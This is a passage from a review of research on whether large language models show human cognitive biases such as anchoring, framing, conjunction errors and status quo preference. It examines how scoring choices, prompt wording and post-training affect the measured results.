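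The reversals need checking, however, because Kraishan replaced the battery's own scoring formula. Malberg and colleagues use

m = k × (|control answer − y₁| − |treatment answer − y₂|) ÷ (the larger of the two distances)

where y₁ and y₂ are reference values. When both are zero, this formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's does the opposite. The same k therefore gives opposite signs. Kraishan states that a positive score always means the human direction, but also that the study applied the battery's k "as specified", and the article does not mention flipping it to suit the new formula. An unflipped k would make an ordinary human framing effect look like a reversal in every model at once. Similar training at different companies could also produce a uniform reversal, so the pattern alone doesn't settle the matter. Kraishan released the data and code,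 which should.

Kraishan compared reasoning with non-reasoning models by the size of each shift, so the comparison doesn't depend on the sign. Averaged over the 30 tests, the shifts were 0.031 larger in the reasoning models, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. This isn't reliable evidence of a difference, but it suggests that any reduction in the reasoning models is small. However, random variation between answers can't cancel out when signs are ignored, so even an unbiased model would have a positive average shift size. If its choices on an 11-option scale varied with a standard deviation of one option, ten answers per version would give an average of about 0.036.

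Longer reasoning also didn't reliably reduce the shifts in any of the four models, though Kraishan could test only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude used an average of 437 to 620 tokens when reasoning was on and never came near the higher limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even when told not to reason.

Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five tests, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = .057). With only five tests, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, can't give a p-value below .0625 even when all five changes point the same way. The models are also from an earlier generation than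 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### Anchoring in stronger models

Earlier studies had suggested that reasoning does reduce anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions with the help of DeepSeek-R1. For 60 of them, the model being tested first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, as in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment. One asked about the number of fjords in Norway, with 2,500 as the anchor. The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant statement. For example, a question about a pelican's weight came after a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large enough, which for the higher-or-lower questions meant an anchoring index above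 0.4.

| Model | Anchored, higher-or-lower questions | Anchored, irrelevant numbers | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The reasoning models had the lowest totals, but their lead over GPT-4o was small. On the 60 higher-or-lower questions, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 and GPT-4o on 22. On the questions that followed irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The models also differ in size and training, so reasoning might not explain even this small gap. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the anchoring index because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions, so a reversed effect could count as anchoring.

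In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model haggle with another over an item from an online marketplace. In some runs, they instructed the seller to open above its target price. They scored the buyer's result on a scale where 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the most the buyer would accept. The table shows how far this score fell when the seller opened high.

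| Buyer | Fall in buyer's result | Fall when warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a model based on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning. Takenami and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduces anchoring, but it may only have helped o1 use the warning.

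The design also makes it hard to attribute the losses to anchoring, since the instruction may have changed how the seller bargained throughout. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened $200 higher than in the run without the instruction, and the final price was $300 higher. Anchoring alone would be unlikely to raise the final price by more than the opening offer rose, so the instruction probably also made the seller less willing to concede.

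*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reported that anchoring persisted in the GPT series from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and that changing the prompt did little to remove it. Those models all predate 2025, but more recent experiments, including *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), show no steady decline as models improve.

In that experiment, models counted the errors in a passage after reading a prompt that included a suggested number. An index of how far the suggestion moved the count reached 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4o. It never exceeded 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, but the Gemini models missed many errors regardless of the suggested number, so the low figure isn't clear evidence that they resist anchoring.

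Anchors can also push a model's answers away from them. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested models on finding security flaws in software. Six models' answers shifted toward the anchor, while a GPT model's shifted away from it. Answers from Mistral's model shifted toward weakly worded anchors and away from strongly worded ones.

### When an anchor is information

Part of the disagreement may come from what the models have already learned. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave anchoring questions to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented commodities, the index was about 0.95, so the model gave back almost exactly the anchor. The index for people is about 0.49.

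An index near 1 looks like an extreme bias, but Bose points out that for an invented quantity the anchor is the only information available. Using it is arguably rational. A simple model of estimation makes the point more precise. Suppose someone combines their own estimate with a number from elsewhere:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If only the anchor changes, the anchoring index equals w. When the two sources are independent and have no consistent error, the most accurate weight is

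w = own variance ÷ (own variance + anchor's variance)

where each variance measures how unreliable that source is. Someone who knows the answer should use a weight of 0, and someone who knows nothing should use a weight close to 1. If the anchor is as reliable as the person's own estimate, the best weight is 0.5, close to the human figure. The same index of 0.5 would be an error if the number came from a slot machine, because the best weight would then be 0.

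This could reconcile some of the findings on reasoning. A model that reasons about the number of fjords in Norway may recall related facts and rely less on the anchor. In Kraishan's budget questions, the model has no fact to recall, so it has nothing to replace the anchor with, even if it reasons further. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Bose notes that a proper test would need questions on which the model has partial knowledge, and has not run one.

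*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a more direct way to separate bias from sensible use of information. The model sees the same anchors from two sources, a random-number generator and a "reliable reference source". The anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 900 gives anchors of 1,350 and 600. For each source, the researchers calculate an anchoring index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors. They then subtract the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones.

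Suppose a model answers 1,080 after the high anchor and 720 after the low one. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 and the anchors by a factor of 2.25, which is 1.5², so the index is 0.5. If the model gives these answers for both sources, the difference between the indexes is 0, and the model doesn't distinguish a random number from a reliable one. If it gives them only for the reliable source and answers 900 after either random number, the difference is 0.5, and its use of the anchors is reasonable. A test with only one kind of source wouldn't show whether the model distinguishes between the two.

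Anchors in negotiations and error counts can also be informative. A seller's opening price is some evidence of what the seller will accept, and a user who mentions five errors may well know that there are five. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how an earlier score can act as an anchor when one model grades another's work.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses "anchoring" even more loosely, to mean being swayed by whichever search result comes first. Swapping the order of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, had an effect of 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models from a panel that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This shows that recent models are sensitive to irrelevant details, but it provides little evidence about how they treat numbers.

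### Framing with and without the experiment's name

Bose also tested framing, using the disease problem and an invented counterpart about a logistics failure. The prompt named the psychological effect being tested in half of the runs and presented the problem as a routine task in the other half.

| Problem | Framing effect, routine task | Framing effect, experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
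| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

When the prompt presented a routine task, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option, whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths, so it showed almost no framing effect. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the certain option 99.4% of the time for lives saved and 37.5% of the time for deaths, a larger effect than in people. The effect a researcher found would therefore depend on whether the prompt mentioned framing.

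Neither result looks like a copy of human choices. Bose used a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, a model that had learned the students' choices exactly would choose the certain option about 79% of the time for lives saved and 14% for deaths, a framing effect of 65 points. The named version produced a similar effect but chose the certain option much more often. The routine version's effect was far from 65 points.

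The wording may still have influenced answers in the routine version despite the small effect, because a strong preference for the certain option can hide a framing effect. The odds that Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the certain option were about nine times as high when the outcomes were described as lives saved as when they were described as deaths. If a model already chose it 98% of the time for deaths, the same change in odds would raise the share for lives saved to only 99.8%. That difference of under two points would be too small to distinguish from zero with Bose's roughly 160 answers per condition.

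Adding one sentence to the prompt reversed the effect. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the framing effect became −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented one. Bose treats this as a response to an instruction, not as evidence about how sceptical people choose. These framing results all come from one model and one scenario of each kind.

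The same model therefore showed no framing effect, a larger one than people show, or a reversed one, depending on the prompt. If a check of the scoring confirms Kraishan's reversal, seven more models would show a reversed effect, in their case without any such description.

### Famous questions, scoring and wording

Psychology textbooks describe the disease problem and its usual result, so a model may have learned how participants are expected to answer. Memory of the published figures can't fully explain Bose's framing results, because the effect was larger on the invented problem. But the model may have learned the usual pattern of framing experiments and followed it once the prompt named one.

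Memorisation seems a more likely explanation for another of Bose's results. A classic conformity experiment asks people to judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt named this experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the wrong answer 46% of the time. It did so only 4% of the time when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines. For similar reasons, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) left a famous anchoring question about African countries in the United Nations out of its final rankings. That study covered small models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, which are now mainly of historical interest.

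The measured size of a bias also depends on the scoring formula. If an answer moves by one option on a seven-point scale, Kraishan's formula gives a shift of 0.17 wherever the move happens. With reference values of zero, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 for a move between options 1 and 2 but only 0.14 for a move between options 6 and 7. For the same answers, two biases can therefore look equally large under Kraishan's formula and differ by a factor of three under Malberg and colleagues' formula.

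In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases and counted how often each model gave the answer a biased person would give. Average rates ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Larger models and more detailed prompts often produced fewer biased answers, though more detail made one bias worse. These percentages are hard to interpret without a control version of each question, because a model that answered a two-option question at random would look biased half the time.

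One of their framing examples also tests arithmetic. It asks the model to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but a model could choose the second because of poor arithmetic as easily as because of the appeal of the word "success". The disease problem avoids this confusion because both descriptions refer to the same outcomes.

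The studies also used different temperatures. Kraishan used 1, Bose used 0.7, and Knipper and colleagues tested 24 of their models only at 0.2, which sharpens the output distribution and could have enlarged some biases and hidden others. In the experiment on software flaws, however, changing the temperature did not account for the results.

Researchers who agree on a definition of anchoring can still test it in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment by combining nine models with different personas, anchor distances, anchor presentations, questions and rules for outliers. The paper aimed to show that such choices can lead to opposite conclusions, and it argues for fixing them in advance. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro (2026) of eleven biases in eight models, in which prompt wording was the main source of uncertainty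 for most biases. Many effects looked significant when Pagliaro counted individual answers but failed a stricter test that compared different wordings.

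## Errors of belief and patterns of preference

The common claim predicts that a model will have the tendencies people share, both on questions with a correct answer, such as the number of fjords in Norway, and on questions of preference, such as the disease problem. Experiments suggest that the two kinds of question differ. Large models now avoid many standard human errors about probability, but their choices about risk, loss, delay and change resemble people's in some tests and not in others.

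### The rational answer to each kind of question

For beliefs, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 sick and 990 healthy people test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 90 ÷ 1,080, or 8.3%. People often give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error known as base-rate neglect.

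For choices, the standard is expected utility:

expected utility = p₁ × u(w₁) + p₂ × u(w₂) + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and u(w) is how much the person values ending up with total wealth w. The theory allows any level of risk-taking as long as a person's choices are consistent with one another, so researchers usually need at least two choices to find a violation.

Kahneman and Tversky designed such a pair of questions in 1979. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain gain in the first question and the gamble in the second.

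Expected utility can't produce this reversal. If utility is the square root of wealth and you own nothing else, the certain option is worth √1,500, or 38.7, and the gamble is worth the average of √1,000 and √2,000, or 38.2, so you should choose the certain option both times. The reversal appears if people value gains and losses separately, as in the disease problem. If the value of a gain is the square root of its size, a certain $500 is worth 22.4 and a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth 15.8. For losses, these values become −22.4 and −15.8, so the gamble is the better option.

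### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on this pair and 15 other classic problems. Of the 16 problems, six concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs. They chose a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each company, and collected 100 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.5. They revised the paper in January 2026, but all 12 models came out in 2024 or earlier.

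They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the typical human error) or other. For the gamble pair, the rational answer was to choose the certain option both times. Choosing the gamble both times counted as "other", although a person who enjoys risk could do so without violating expected utility theory. The table shows the share of human-like answers to the six preference problems.

| Problem | What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
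|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity (the gamble pair) | Avoid risk with gains, seek it with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | Overweight small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing | Judge each gain or loss in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion | Prefer known odds to unknown ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
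| Hyperbolic discounting | Show more impatience about today than about later dates | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Most of Claude 3 Opus's answers were human-like on four of the six preference problems, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On the belief problems, the larger and newer models tended to be more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally most of the time, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five.

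An earlier study, *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2024), found a similar divergence when it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 biases. The models matched the human pattern in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution and more biased on those that depended on preferences.

The trend in preferences has less support than the trend in beliefs. When Bini and colleagues compared large models with smaller ones, the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant, though the fall in rational answers was. They also treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, even though it is newer and scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge. Most of the shares in the table are 0% or 100%, so collecting 100 answers mainly established how each model responded to one wording of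 one problem, and only six of the problems tested preferences.

An answer that isn't human-like may not be rational either. On probability weighting, none of the large models made the human error, but Claude and Gemini never gave the rational answer. As stand-ins for human investors, these models would be wrong in a way that neither human data nor economic theory predicts.

### Forecasts from a chart

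The belief results were less tidy when the task was forecasting. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models a chart of 40 values of a random quantity and asked for the next ones. Each value depended partly on the one before:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

Here ρ, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. People overestimate persistence in such series, so someone who treated ρ as 0.6 would forecast 30.

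GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the persistence about correctly when forecasting one step ahead, while smaller models from the same families overestimated it, as people do. But the large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead, where the best forecast in the example is almost zero. They overestimated it even one step ahead when the prompt gave them the formula and the type of process, information that had made no difference to human participants. These models could therefore answer textbook probability problems correctly and still extrapolate too much from a chart.

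### Probability errors in newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, by Jhang, covers more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Besides the anchoring test described in the previous section, it has four experiments:

- **Hindsight.** The model estimates the probability of an outcome. In a separate call, it learns that the outcome happened and has to estimate what it would have predicted from the situation alone. People's estimates rise once they know the outcome.
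- **Base rates.** The model works out problems like the disease test above, with base rates of 1, 10 and 30%.
- **Conjunctions.** The model reads a character sketch and estimates the probability of an unlikely statement and of that statement combined with a fitting one. For example, Tomasz spends his weekends photographing birds. He can't be more likely to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver, but people often judge such combinations as more likely.
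- **Status quo and defaults.** The model estimates the probability that one of two options is better for someone. The prompt says that one is the current arrangement or the preselected setting, and that this was decided at random and switching costs nothing.

Jhang wrote most of the scenarios for the last three experiments from scratch, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. The table gives the average effects when the model answered with a single number, in percentage points except for the anchoring index. A positive number means the effect was in the same direction as in humans.

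| Model | Anchoring index, random number | Hindsight | Conjunction | Status quo | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −2.3 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −3.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | −1.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −4.0 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 | 0.0 | 9.6 | −1.1 | 1.5 |
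| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −7.8 | 13.0 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

Every model's average error on base rates was below 0.03 points, so Jhang dropped the planned tests of that bias. After this and other screening, 45 preregistered tests remained, and the data confirmed the prediction in 11. All 11 concern question wording or answer format, such as whether the model gave one estimate or five. Eighteen of the 45 were direct tests for a classic bias, and the data confirmed the prediction in none of them.

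A failed test can mean there was too little data, but the estimates for the models in the first four rows are fairly precise. For hindsight, conjunctions, the status quo and defaults, all their 95% intervals exclude effects of 2 points or more in the human direction. The anchoring figures for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B are too uncertain to mean much. Both models showed the conjunction error, at 9.6 and 13.0 points, so the error hasn't disappeared from smaller or older models.

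When the anchors came from the reliable source instead, the index rose to 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Sonnet 5.5, so these models responded differently to the two sources. But many of the questions were about facts the models could already recall.

The hindsight results depend heavily on whether the models are told to set the outcome aside. With that instruction, the newer models slightly overcorrected. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were about 46 points higher than its original predictions and Gemini 3.8 Flash's at low reasoning were about 9 points higher, while Sonnet 5.5's barely moved. GPT-6.1 Sol may have interpreted the question as being about whether the outcome had happened, and it had that information. An experimenter could therefore report either a huge hindsight bias or none for the same model.

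The base-rate result is the hardest to reconcile with the common claim. People share the error of base-rate neglect, so averaging their answers would preserve it. A model that gives the exact answer must have got it some other way, most obviously by doing the calculation.

### Conjunction errors and human noise

The conjunction error has nearly disappeared from the largest models within a few years. Binz and Schulz's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 made the error on the best-known example, in which people judge that Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, chose the less likely combination in 18 of 20 trials of a similar problem, compared with 10 of 20 people.

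*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) made a much larger comparison. In 2020, researchers had asked Americans for 78 probabilities about the coming presidential election, such as the chance that Biden would win both Ohio and Michigan. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant. The model had access to only its seven most recent answers.

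| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which it was rated above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 100% and the sum for Trump and Biden in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5's training data may have included the 2020 election results, but its answers don't seem to simply repeat them. For example, it gave Trump the better chance of winning Georgia, which Biden won.

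Noise alone can make people break the conjunction rule, as Costello and Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), so the human figure of 58.5% doesn't measure the size of a shared bias. Suppose someone believes that B has a 30% chance and "A and B" has a 25% chance, but each answer includes random error. "A and B" will get the higher number about 36% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 12% of the time if the standard deviation is 3 points. In both cases, the answers would still average 30% and 25%, which is consistent with the rule.

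GPT-5's lower rate is therefore partly what the common claim predicts, since less noise means fewer violations. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that the model may do better because its answers vary less from one occasion to the next. But noise doesn't fully explain the human error in cases like Linda's. Costello and Watts point out that Tversky and Kahneman designed that problem to produce the error, and that most combinations don't produce it. Jhang's character sketches follow the same design, so the fact that the newer models show no average error on them is better evidence that a shared bias has gone.

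### Judging causes

Models also seldom make human errors when they reason about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 problems in which either of two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 10% chance on a given night, and an alarm rings if either happens. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is 0.10 ÷ 0.19, or 53%. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, the chance falls back to 10%, which psychologists call explaining away because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm.

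People typically lower their estimate too little. They also tend to treat the two causes as related even when they know nothing about the effect, so hearing about an earthquake makes a burglary seem more likely to them. Most of the models lowered their estimates more than people did and treated the causes as independent, but a minority linked the causes as people do. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt made this error more common in models, though still less so than in people.

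The human pattern may not be entirely a mistake. According to *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, another version of the study, people seem to allow for causes that the problem doesn't mention, while most models apply the stated rules more literally. A real burglar alarm, for example, can ring for other reasons, and a power cut might make both burglaries and false alarms more likely. Someone who asked a strictly literal model how people would judge an accident or a crime would miss the effect of this background knowledge.

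### The status quo

Some experiments have found that language models favour the status quo, as people do, but others have found no such preference or a preference against it. If their preferences were simply more human-like than their beliefs, models should favour the status quo consistently.

In *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the University of Waterloo reports that its researchers sent 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts about subjects such as cars, heating and climate policy. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% if it was new. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), by Horton, Filippas and Manning, also found a strong preference for the status quo. Its simulated decision-makers divided a transport budget between highways and car safety, and favoured whichever division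 the prompt described as the current one. The preference was weaker in GPT-4o than in the other models.

Malberg and colleagues' models, however, preferred change on average, and Jhang found no effect of a status quo label in either direction. Much of the disagreement could come from what the prompts imply. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and replacing it takes money and effort, so a prompt that describes a policy as existing gives two reasons to keep it. Jhang's prompts removed both reasons by stating that the current arrangement was random and that switching was free. They also asked which option was probably better for someone else, which is closer to asking for a belief than for a choice. In the same experiment, advice from an informed adviser moved the newer models' estimates by 50 to 72 points, so they did respond to relevant information.

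The business scenarios in Malberg and colleagues' tests may contain the opposite hint, because a manager weighing options in a written case usually has some reason to consider changing course. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have run the Waterloo and Malberg questions on the same models while holding the costs and history of each option constant.

The form of the question could also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models tended to answer "no" and to favour inaction in moral dilemmas. But a general tendency to answer "no" would lower the figures for both existing and new plans, so it wouldn't by itself explain the 36-point gap in the Waterloo study.

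Some of that gap may not be a bias. A preference for existing plans is consistent with expected utility theory if it is no larger than the cost of switching. The Waterloo models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them, in both Norway and Canada, which is a clearer sign of a problem. Most new cars in Norway are electric, so sharpening would have made the models recommend them more often than people buy them. Training text that lags behind current sales is a more likely explanation.

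### When the answer can be calculated

Evidence on loss aversion doesn't fit a simple split between rational beliefs and human preferences either. The usual measure is how many times more heavily people weigh a loss than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known estimate, from 1992, is 2.25. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the figure for ChatGPT was 1.09 when it made choices without any research to read. When the researchers showed it a human study, its choices depended on which one it saw, and it accepted 51% more lotteries after one paper than after another. Kraishan's models also differ from the human pattern, with loss-aversion scores that were negative, if the sign is right.

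Instructions can also change preferences in unexpected directions. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers on preference problems by about 4 points. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid those mistakes. On the three problems used for this test, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 points and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. Bose's prompts had a similar effect when they named the framing experiment. Describing a human bias to a model can apparently lead the model to show that bias, even when the prompt warns against it.

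Whether a model can calculate the answer may matter more than whether the question concerns a belief or a preference. In a later experiment, Jhang gave four models without built-in reasoning a framing problem that has a correct answer. Two groups make up 60% and 40% of a population, and the prompt gives either the success rate or the failure rate of each. The model must calculate the overall success rate, which is the same under both descriptions. The models' answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average, and Gemma 4 accounted for nearly all of the error. When the prompt asked for the arithmetic step by step, the difference fell to zero. On base-rate problems, the same request reduced the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8.

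Calculation can't settle the disease problem, since both programmes save 200 people on average. Many questions about risk and delay also can't be answered by calculation alone, because the answer depends on how much one dislikes risk or waiting. When a preference question looks like arithmetic, as many loss-aversion gambles do, a model may just compute the expected value and end up less loss-averse than people. A model may also make human-like errors on belief questions with no obvious calculation, such as a long-range forecast from a chart or an estimate of an invented quantity.

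## Whether the biases come from human text

A resemblance between a model's bias and a human one doesn't prove that the model inherited it from people. Birds and bats both have wings, but neither inherited them from the other. The resemblance is also often loose. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models reasoning tasks from psychology and found that their wrong answers often differed from the typical human ones. When a model does make the human error, the best evidence about the cause comes from experiments that change the model's training and then measure the bias again.

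### Five ways to get a human-like bias

A model that shows a framing effect on the disease problem could have acquired it in at least five ways.

| Cause | How it could produce the effect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The training text contains people's biased answers, and the model reproduces them | The pretrained model shows the effect, and removing such answers from the text shrinks it |
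| Wording as a clue | Writers who mention survivors tend to favour the plan, so the model treats the wording as a recommendation | The effect fades when the prompt says that a coin toss determined the wording |
| Raters' preferences | Raters reward the answers they would have given themselves | The effect appears or grows in post-training, and its size depends on who the raters are |
| Independent shortcut | The model finds an easy rule, such as taking guaranteed good outcomes and avoiding guaranteed bad ones | A model trained on text without the bias develops it anyway |
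| Test artefact | The order of the options, their labels or the scoring produces the shift | The effect disappears when the researcher changes the layout |

The common claim that language models inherit human biases assumes that they copy them from human text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use. A model that treats wording as a clue also depends on human text, but it has learned a fact about how people write, and acting on that fact may be sensible. For example, if surgeons who quote a survival rate usually recommend the operation, a patient who hears one can infer that the surgeon probably recommends it.

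A language model could develop a shortcut without learning it from human text. Even a network that had never seen human writing could benefit from leaning towards typical values, as the brain does in the models that Oprea and Woodford review.

These causes can combine, and a single comparison rarely separates them all. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that chat models favour options whose rewards were high relative to the alternatives presented with them, sometimes over options with higher absolute rewards. It also gives preliminary evidence of this bias in models without post-training. If that holds up, raters can't be the only source, but the bias could still come from copying or from a shortcut.

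### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on three human biases.

- **Decoy effect.** People shift towards an option when a clearly worse version of it joins the list. In one question, a $130 phone has a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone has a rating of 60. The decoy costs $438 and also has a rating of 60. Nobody should want it, but it makes the $350 phone more popular.
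- **Certainty effect.** People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, yet they prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so expected utility theory requires the same answer to both.
- **Belief bias.** People judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but isn't valid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones.

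For the first two biases, the score is the share of answers that favour a target option when the biasing feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. For belief bias, it is the accuracy on arguments where judging by believability gives the right answer, minus the accuracy on arguments about invented objects. The table gives the scores before and after post-training.

| Bias | GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
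|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Most scores rose, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that post-training can add biases or strengthen existing ones. The main exception is Flan-T5's −0.18. That model chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so its score had little room to rise.

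But a score near zero before tuning doesn't show that the pretrained model was unbiased. GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time in the decoy questions. The researchers used every order of the options, so a model that always chooses the last one picks the target in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option questions. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, which is about what GPT-3 got. On the certainty questions, which always have two options, always choosing the last option would give a score of exactly 0.

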